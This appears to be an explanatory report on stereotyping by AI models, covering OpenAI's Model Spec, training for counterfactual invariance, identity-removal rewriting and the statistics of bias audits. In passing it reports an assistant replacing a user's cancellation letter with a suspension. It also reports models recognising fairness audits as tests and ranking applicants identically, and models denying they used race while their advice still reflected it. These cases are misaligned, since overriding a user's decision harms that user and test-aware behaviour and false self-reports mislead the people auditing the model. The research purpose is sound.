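Under OpenAI's public rules, its models should now use what they know about a user, within limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the rules on October 29, 2026, and explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

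*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes new guidance that a model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. A stereotype is an overgeneralization, so this guidance is close to the relevance standard with a requirement for evidence added, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The Spec also allows a model to help users reflect on a decision, but the model must not treat its prediction of their eventual choice as one they have already made. Yang's assistant broke that rule when it replaced a cancellation letter with a suspension.

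The guidance says the model should work information about the user into the answer silently or naturally when possible, which could make stereotypes harder to notice. This spares users from being reminded of their personal details in every reply, but they can't correct assumptions they never see. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The festival question, where culture is relevant but the user hasn't stated theirs, would be a more useful example than a plainly racist salary figure.

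Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, as relying more on character and virtue, and OpenAI's Spec as relying more on rules. Outsiders can check a specific rule more easily, for example by comparing two salary figures. Good character, if training produces it, might handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

### Why ordinary training increases the differences

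Training a model to be more helpful can make it treat groups less equally. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, show how this happens and test four ways to limit it. Counterfactual invariance requires that the substance of an answer stay the same when only the identity in the prompt changes. Let x and x′ be a counterfactual prompt pair, Y the model's answer, and H(Y) its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For every possible h, the requirement is

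P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

Responses to different users may use different names and pronouns, but they must give the same advice. No program can extract H exactly from free text, so the researchers use a reward model's score as a substitute.

A reward model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with this loss for each pair:

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

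where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would change nothing. The model therefore has no reason to score answers to different prompts on a common scale.

The chatbot then learns from these scores through reinforcement learning. In the method the researchers used, called GRPO, it writes 16 answers to one prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above it. Answers to x never compete with answers to x′. Suppose a reward model scores a warm answer and a direct answer like this:

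| Prompt mentions | Warm answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 6 | 5 |
| A man | 5 | 6 |

GRPO will train the chatbot to be warm when the prompt mentions a woman and direct when it mentions a man, though nobody intended that.

Demir and colleagues found such a preference in a real reward model by scoring identical answers under both prompts of a pair. On average, answers scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and about the same amount higher for a man instead of a woman. This constant advantage does no harm in GRPO because it cancels within each group of answers. But answers also scored higher under the prompt the chatbot had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Because this bonus doesn't cancel, it rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the race or gender in the prompt.

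### Four ways to train for invariance

All four remedies connect the two prompts during training:

- Response matching penalizes the chatbot when the two prompts lead it to different probabilities for the next word.
- Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and averages the scores, after a program has swapped words such as "she" and "he" where needed.
- Reward expectation matching penalizes a gap between the average score of the answers to one prompt and the average score of the answers to the other.
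- Transformed reward expectation matching makes the same kind of comparison but scores both sets of answers under one prompt at a time, again with the words swapped.

The table of warm and direct answers shows why the last step matters. Once the chatbot has learned to tailor its answers, both groups' answers average 6, so reward expectation matching finds no gap to penalize. The transformed version takes the direct answers written for the man, rewords them to refer to a woman, and scores them under her prompt. They get 5, while the warm answers written for her get 6. In full, it adds this penalty:

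½ × (average score of her answers − average score of his reworded answers, both under her prompt)² + ½ × (the same comparison under his prompt)²

Here the penalty is ½ × 1² + ½ × 1² = 1. It falls to zero if both people get the same mixture of warm and direct answers.

To test the methods, Demir and colleagues built 2,582 counterfactual prompt pairs that differed in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). A language model labelled each pair using a policy developed with experts. Under these labels, identity should make no difference to the response in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, but should make a difference in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach was acceptable in the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date. The labels apply the relevance standard pair by pair, and they are the most contestable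 part of the method.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. They then trained separate copies with each method, using only pairs in which identity should make no difference. Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but did worse on all four qualities that AI judges rated: stable substance, equal assumptions about ability, neutral tone and no unrequested comments about identity. It also had the largest gap on a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Models trained with the four remedies were about as helpful on prompts that mentioned no group. The transformed method got the best ratings.

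The other methods failed for different reasons. Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on free text, because small differences in wording added up over a long answer. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, a model trained this way advised a white user to invest, find extra income and pay off debt, but referred a Black user to workshops at Black-led nonprofits and churches. Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes, but the model added whole paragraphs about identity that nobody had requested. Averaging the scores also allows unequal treatment, because an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other gets more credit than one that scores 5 under both.

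The methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. They were less successful when the researchers added other kinds of prompts to the training. The transformed method still improved the ratings on pairs where identity should make no difference and kept answers good where identity mattered. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary GRPO, and the model got fewer of Wang and colleagues' questions right when a group difference mattered.

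The ratings could also miss the kind of harm in the salary example. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. A suggestion of $90,000 looks reasonable to a judge who never sees that the model suggested $95,000 to the other applicant. Training could miss the gap too, because a reward model may score both figures equally. For questions with numerical answers, comparing the numbers directly would be safer.

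### Removing identity before the model answers

A developer can also leave the model alone and change what it reads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, do this in three stages:

1. A program finds statements of identity in the question, and a language model decides for each whether removing it would change the information needed for the answer.
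2. A language model rewrites the question without the irrelevant statements and then answers the new version.
3. If the developer wants personalization, a model adjusts the style of that answer to the user, and a check confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. If it has, the user gets the neutral answer.

For example, a user might mention being in high school and then ask about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method removes the mention of school and keeps "Jewish males", because the answer depends on it.

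The researchers tested three open models with 18 stated identities on factual accuracy, difficult exam questions, ambiguous questions and refusals of harmful requests. They measured how far each identity's score was from the average:

bias = average over identities of |score for this identity − mean score|

The first two stages cut this bias by 77, 89, 73 and 57 percent on the four tests, though the absolute differences were mostly small to begin with. On factual accuracy, for example, Llama 3.3's bias fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15. The 89 percent reduction on exam questions comes largely from gpt-oss, whose bias fell from 4.5 points to 0.25. The other two models' bias fell by 53 and 63 percent.

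Llama remained as accurate with the method, answering 80.5 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 80.3 percent when the prompt gave no identity. The optional third stage also worked in a limited test, where answers for high-school and PhD readers differed in reading level but were similarly accurate.

People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8 percent of them, leaving about six errors. In one, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. That error is harmless, but removing "woman" from a question about zolpidem would not be. The 500 questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so a medical service would need to know how often this error happens with medical questions.

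The method handles only identities that users state, not those suggested by dialect or conversation history. Jin and colleagues proposed rewriting questions in a default style, which could help with dialect. Translating the salary question into standard English before giving it to OLMo-2 would presumably have removed most of the gap. But that would treat the dialect as something to correct, and only its speakers would be affected by translation mistakes.

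Other cues are part of the question. A request for Diwali recipes needs the word "Diwali", which also suggests the user's religion. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that an earlier conversation about a tight budget can lower the salary a model suggests, but a user who next asks which flat to rent probably wants the assistant to remember the budget. No rewriting step can remove the hint and keep the information when the same words carry both, so the model itself has to use the information without drawing the stereotyped conclusion.

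### Instructing the model or asking the user

The simplest remedy is an instruction not to make assumptions about the user, but it is unreliable. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 test, it removed nearly all the group differences on political questions but left the salary gap unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared a similar instruction with their rewriting method. The instruction cut bias by 73 percent on exam questions and by about 10 percent on factual and ambiguous questions, but increased it by 32 percent on harmful requests. For a user who mentioned being born in 1985, however, the instruction worked slightly better than rewriting. A developer would have to test an instruction on each model and each kind of question before relying on it.

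A model can avoid guessing by asking the user. Under OpenAI's Spec, according to Mowshowitz, models should seek clarification as needed and, where possible, cover the different readings of an ambiguous question. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, so Wang and colleagues recommend that translation programs show both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user choose.

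A question is worth asking when

(1 − chance that the guess is right) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a menu for the wrong festival wastes two minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes ten seconds. If the assistant is 80 percent sure of the festival, guessing wastes 24 seconds on average, so it should ask. At 95 percent, guessing wastes 6 seconds on average, so it should guess and say which festival it assumed. With a drug dose, a wrong guess could do so much harm that the assistant should ask, or list both doses, unless it is practically certain.

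This rule can fail because a stereotype also distorts the assistant's confidence. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that a user named Priya celebrates Diwali, but only 60 percent of its users with that name do, it will guess when it should ask. Developers could reduce this problem by checking how often the assistant's guesses are right for each kind of cue.

Asking what a person needs usually makes more sense than asking who they are. "Which festival are you cooking for?" is a normal question, while "Are you Hindu?" is intrusive and less useful. For investment advice, an assistant could ask how much risk the user will accept, as Balasubramanian's results suggested. The reply also gives the assistant evidence about this particular person. It can reveal a wrong guess before that guess shapes what the user does, as a user's response to an unfamiliar item can in a recommender's feed.

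### Whether the training carries over

Penalizing every difference would make models less useful. When Demir and colleagues doubled the weight of their penalty, the gap in yes-or-no decisions shrank further, but the answers became less helpful and the judges rated them lower. A company competing on helpfulness would have a reason to choose a weak penalty, particularly because users rarely see the answers other people get.

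Training against one cue may also do little about others. Demir and colleagues used stated race and gender, and their word-swapping program doesn't change names or subtler cues. Hofmann and colleagues found that open stereotypes about African Americans became more positive between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, while hidden ones about their dialect did not. A model could therefore score better on prompts that begin "I am Black" and still suggest the same lower salaries for people who never mention their race.

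Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found a similar limit in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of alignment training on older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Less direct training carried over better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

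If stereotyping responds to training in the same way, thousands of matched salary questions might mostly teach a model to handle that kind of question. Examples explaining why race shouldn't change a salary figure, while sex can change a drug dose, might carry over to more situations. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on each kind of example, using only stated race and gender, and then compare the two on names, dialects and castes that neither saw in training. The comparison should include the notes the models save about users. Demir and colleagues trained only answers, but a model could give two beginners the same explanation today while recording that one is weak at mathematics.

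## Auditing models and giving users control

An audit compares the answers that different users would get, which Demir and colleagues' judges could not do because they saw one answer at a time. It has five steps:

1. Choose the cues to test, such as the name on an account.
2. Change one cue and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
3. Collect many answers to each version, to learn how much they vary anyway.
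4. Score the differences, preferably without knowing which answer went with which cue.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.

Audits usually use names as the cue because they are easy to swap, but the results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one earlier audit in which models gave worse advice for women's names, and another in which they favoured names typical of white women. Names also suggest more than race and gender. In a check of the names in *AgentFairBench* (2026), they conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they suggested varied with race. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues to the same group can lead to different conclusions, so an audit that tests only names can't rule out bias from dialect or topics.

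### Differences that arise by chance

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so users named Ashley and Anthony would often get different answers even from a model that ignored their names.

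Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whoever asks. An auditor who asks once under each name has a 25 percent chance of seeing education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony, which looks like a stereotype. The opposite pair is equally likely, so the auditor should subtract it:

net rate = P(education for her, engineering for him) − P(engineering for her, education for him)

If the chance of an education answer is p for Ashley and q for Anthony, the net rate is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. When both chances are 50 percent, the net rate is zero. In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT chose education about half the time for Ashley and 5 percent of the time for Anthony, so the net rate was about 45 percent and the name clearly affected the answer.

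Most effects are far smaller than that, and small effects need very large samples. Suppose chance alone makes 1 percent of pairs look stereotyped, half of them in each direction, and the name adds another 0.1 percentage points in the stereotyped direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs about

7.85 × 0.01 / 0.001² ≈ 78,500 pairs

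A company can replay that many chats in an afternoon, but a researcher who enters prompts by hand can't.

### Testing the audit itself

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate, approve or rank fictional job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models were making decisions about other people rather than advising users, but the same checks would work for both.

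Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. If the models had no bias and the comparisons were independent, a 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false alarm 84 percent of the time. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the strongest result with a threshold of 0.05/36, the next strongest with twice that, and so on. None of the 36 passed. One that would have passed without the correction was a 0.047-point advantage for Black job applicants on a five-point scale.

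An audit that finds no bias means little unless it could have detected bias. The researchers planted a gap of 0.50 in the patient rankings and measured 0.48, but they could not reliably tell a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. They also ran a placebo version to see how large a gap chance can produce, comparing made-up groups whose names all came from the same race and gender. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, at least as much as they measured for any demographic group.

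Models can also recognize a test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as tied, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the qualifications varied too, they mentioned a fairness test only 2 percent of the time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so a tie doesn't show that a model ignores race.

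A model is less likely to recognize an audit as a test if the audit uses ordinary chats rather than invented applications. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says that in simulations of ordinary use the model hardly ever reasoned about how it would be graded, but that it did so much more often in some other tests.

### Replaying real chats under different names

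In OpenAI's study of names, which used real chats, Eloundou and colleagues define first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot. They point out that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. When they mixed ordinary chat prompts with prompts from a well-known test of decisions about people, a simple classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly. A model that passes a hiring test could therefore still treat its own users unequally.

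After software had removed personal details from the chats, the researchers took the first message of each and generated new answers to it with different names in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. GPT-4o then compared the answers so that staff did not have to read private chats. The researchers worked with percentages and short general descriptions, and took their published examples from two public collections.

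For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The researchers withheld which answer belonged to whom. An earlier version included this information, and GPT-4o called almost any difference harmful, even after the researchers swapped the labels. They also removed the user's name from the answers, had each pair graded in both orders, and analysed refusals separately.

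Forty people then judged each of about 50 pairs per comparison, so that the researchers could check the grader:

| Names compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The grader is reliable for gender, less so for Asian and Black names, and poor for Hispanic names. Using a grader from another company did not help much. On gender and Hispanic names, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings matched people's about as closely as the first grader's did.

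In 100,000 ordinary chats with GPT-4o mini, answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare, averaging well under 1 percent in each of nine domains, such as education and employment. They were most common in open-ended writing, especially stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, with about 2 percent on stories according to The Decoder's reading of OpenAI's chart. Across 66 tasks, pairs that fit a stereotype were about ten times as common as pairs that reversed one, so chance explains only a small part of the rate.

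GPT-4o mini also gave women simpler explanations slightly more often. The grader rated the woman's answer simpler in 53 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. An experiment with a few hundred requests would usually miss an effect this small, which may be why Van Koevering and Field found that names made no difference. But people agreed only weakly with the grader about which answers were simpler.

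Eloundou and colleagues compared four models on 19 tasks before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and found that harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth as common afterward. Before this stage, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and one named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterward, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

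Reinforcement learning can reduce stereotypes or strengthen them, depending on what it rewards. Demir and colleagues found that it made answers less equal, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but their reward model favoured answers tailored to the race or gender in the prompt. OpenAI may also have added other safeguards during reinforcement learning.

### What the name test leaves out

The test covers only a user's first message, so it can't show what happens in long conversations or when memory contains more than a name. It also keeps the wording the same under every name, so it misses any gap in the answers that arises because women and men write differently or ask about different things. The researchers also removed prompts that hinted at the user's gender or race. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that the study focused on English, two genders and four racial or ethnic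 groups.

OpenAI has repeated a narrower version of the test for newer models. In the April 2026 version, used for GPT-5.5, the user gives a typically male or female name before making a request, such as for a fairytale. The test uses about 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. On a scale where lower is better, OpenAI reports 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, which it describes as roughly level. OpenAI repeated the test in its GPT-5.6 card but gave the results only in a chart.

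These cards cover gender but not race, and GPT-4o is still the grader. OpenAI divides the scores by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary ones, but that ratio may not hold for newer models. Prompts that exposed stereotypes in GPT-4o mini could also miss stereotypes that newer models show elsewhere.

How much bias an audit finds depends heavily on the kind of writing the auditor requests. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four formats. For the group with the highest rate, stereotyped words appeared in 23 percent of stories, 13 percent of notes on workplace incidents, 6.5 percent of descriptions of job applicants and 4 percent of personnel memos. An auditor who flagged rates above 5 percent would flag every group after testing stories but none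 after testing memos. The rate also varied from 9.4 to 12.5 percent when only the random seed, which controls the randomness in each answer, was changed.

However, the four groups looked nearly alike when the researchers combined all the formats. A high rate for every group means the model writes in stereotypes, which is a different fault from treating the groups unequally. An audit of first-person fairness needs to measure the gap between groups as well as the rate.

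Vladimirova and colleagues recommend that every fairness claim come with a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, grader, treatment of refusals and groups tested. The treatment of refusals matters because many audits discard them, which would make a model that refuses one group more often look fair. The card would also show whether the test covered the finished product or only the underlying model. A company could still choose prompts that make its model look fair, but readers could see which ones it chose.

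### Auditing the whole loop

An audit of a self-fulfilling stereotype would have to let a cue act over several sessions. Suppose auditors create invented users who learn programming from an assistant with memory. Each user has ten sessions under a typically female or male name. The auditors then copy each memory and ask for one more exercise under both names. The average difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10, might be:

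| Name during the ten sessions | Female name at the end | Male name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Male | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Changing the name at the end raises the difficulty by 0.1, but changing it during the ten sessions raises it by 0.7. An auditor who swapped only the current name would miss most of the difference, because the assistant's notes would already reflect it. The gap would count as lock-in if it remained after the invented users stated their real level.

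The audit would also need a baseline for how much memory varies by chance. Two users with the same name can end up with different notes because of one chance remark in the first session. Auditors would have to build many separate histories under each name, because sampling a thousand answers from a single history would only measure that history more precisely.

Invented users can't show what real people would ask next. A company could study this in its logs by using the randomness that makes audits difficult. If the same prompt sometimes produces a simple answer and sometimes a detailed one, users get one or the other by chance. The company could rerun each prompt to estimate the odds of a simple answer, then compare users who had the same odds but got different answers. If those who got the simple answer then asked simpler questions than the others did, the answer probably influenced them.

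### Who has the data

Outsiders can send test prompts from their own accounts, but they can't see what most people ask, which notes the service adds, or how many users a gap affects. They also rarely know users' race or gender. OpenAI's researchers had millions of chats but still used names as a stand-in for both.

Data donation lets outsiders audit a model in part. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and give it to researchers, as Dash and colleagues' 80 participants did. Donors can also report their own race and gender. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their files contain only the answers they received. To learn what the model would have told someone else, researchers must ask the question again, possibly after the company has replaced the model. The Princeton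 audit avoided this problem by sending new questions through its participants' accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. The rule covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these.

European law restricts the data most needed to check a model for bias. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data that reveal race, religion, health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not on that list, so auditing a model for gender or age bias is legally easier.

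The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use sensitive data when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must then delete the data and may not pass it on. A general chatbot that suggests a salary to its user would not normally count as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models. Neither the Act nor the proposal gives outside researchers a right to the data.

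Tests with invented names largely avoid these restrictions because they don't involve any real person's race, which may be one reason they are so common. But to find out whether real Black users get worse advice, including because of differences in dialect or topic, auditors need to know which users are Black.

### What users can see and change

Users can correct some guesses themselves by viewing and deleting saved notes, turning memory off or opening a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory. The model can still guess from a user's dialect or the topic of the question, and Jarin and colleagues found that deleting a note can leave traces.

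There is little evidence about how many people use these controls. Only 12 of the 20 participants in the study of software work with ChatGPT knew about them. ChatGPT had saved notes about 65 of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants, so at most 15 had kept its memory empty, deliberately or not. Neither figure measures how often people find a wrong guess and correct it. The companies could count these corrections from their own records. If users deleted inferred notes much more often than notes about things they had stated, that would also suggest bad guesses.

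A user can test whether memory affects a model's answers by asking the same question with memory and then in a temporary chat without it. One answer of each kind is too few, just as it is when asking once as Ashley and once as Anthony. If a model's salary suggestions for one question vary with a standard deviation of $3,000, two answers will differ by about $3,400 on average even when memory has no effect. With ten answers of each kind, a $3,000 gap between the averages would be fairly good evidence that memory affects the suggestions. Few people will ask a question 20 times, but an assistant could offer to do it for them.

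An assistant could also notify users when their identity has influenced an answer. These notices shouldn't rely on the model's own account, because the models in Kantharuban and colleagues' study often denied using race when their recommendations still reflected it. The service could instead list every note it placed in the prompt, although some of those notes may not have affected the answer.

To detect whether a cue actually influenced an answer, the service would have to rerun the question without the cue. As with age prediction, most flags would be wrong if stereotyped answers are rare. If one answer in a thousand contained a stereotype, and a detector caught 95 percent of these but wrongly flagged 5 percent of other answers, only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct, and users would soon ignore them. It would make more sense to run the check only on high-stakes questions whose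 answers are easy to compare, such as questions about salaries.

For everyday questions, the assistant could state the assumption behind its answer, such as "I've assumed you're new to programming." This reveals less about a person than the gender estimate on the TalkTuner dashboard, and the user can correct it in the next message.
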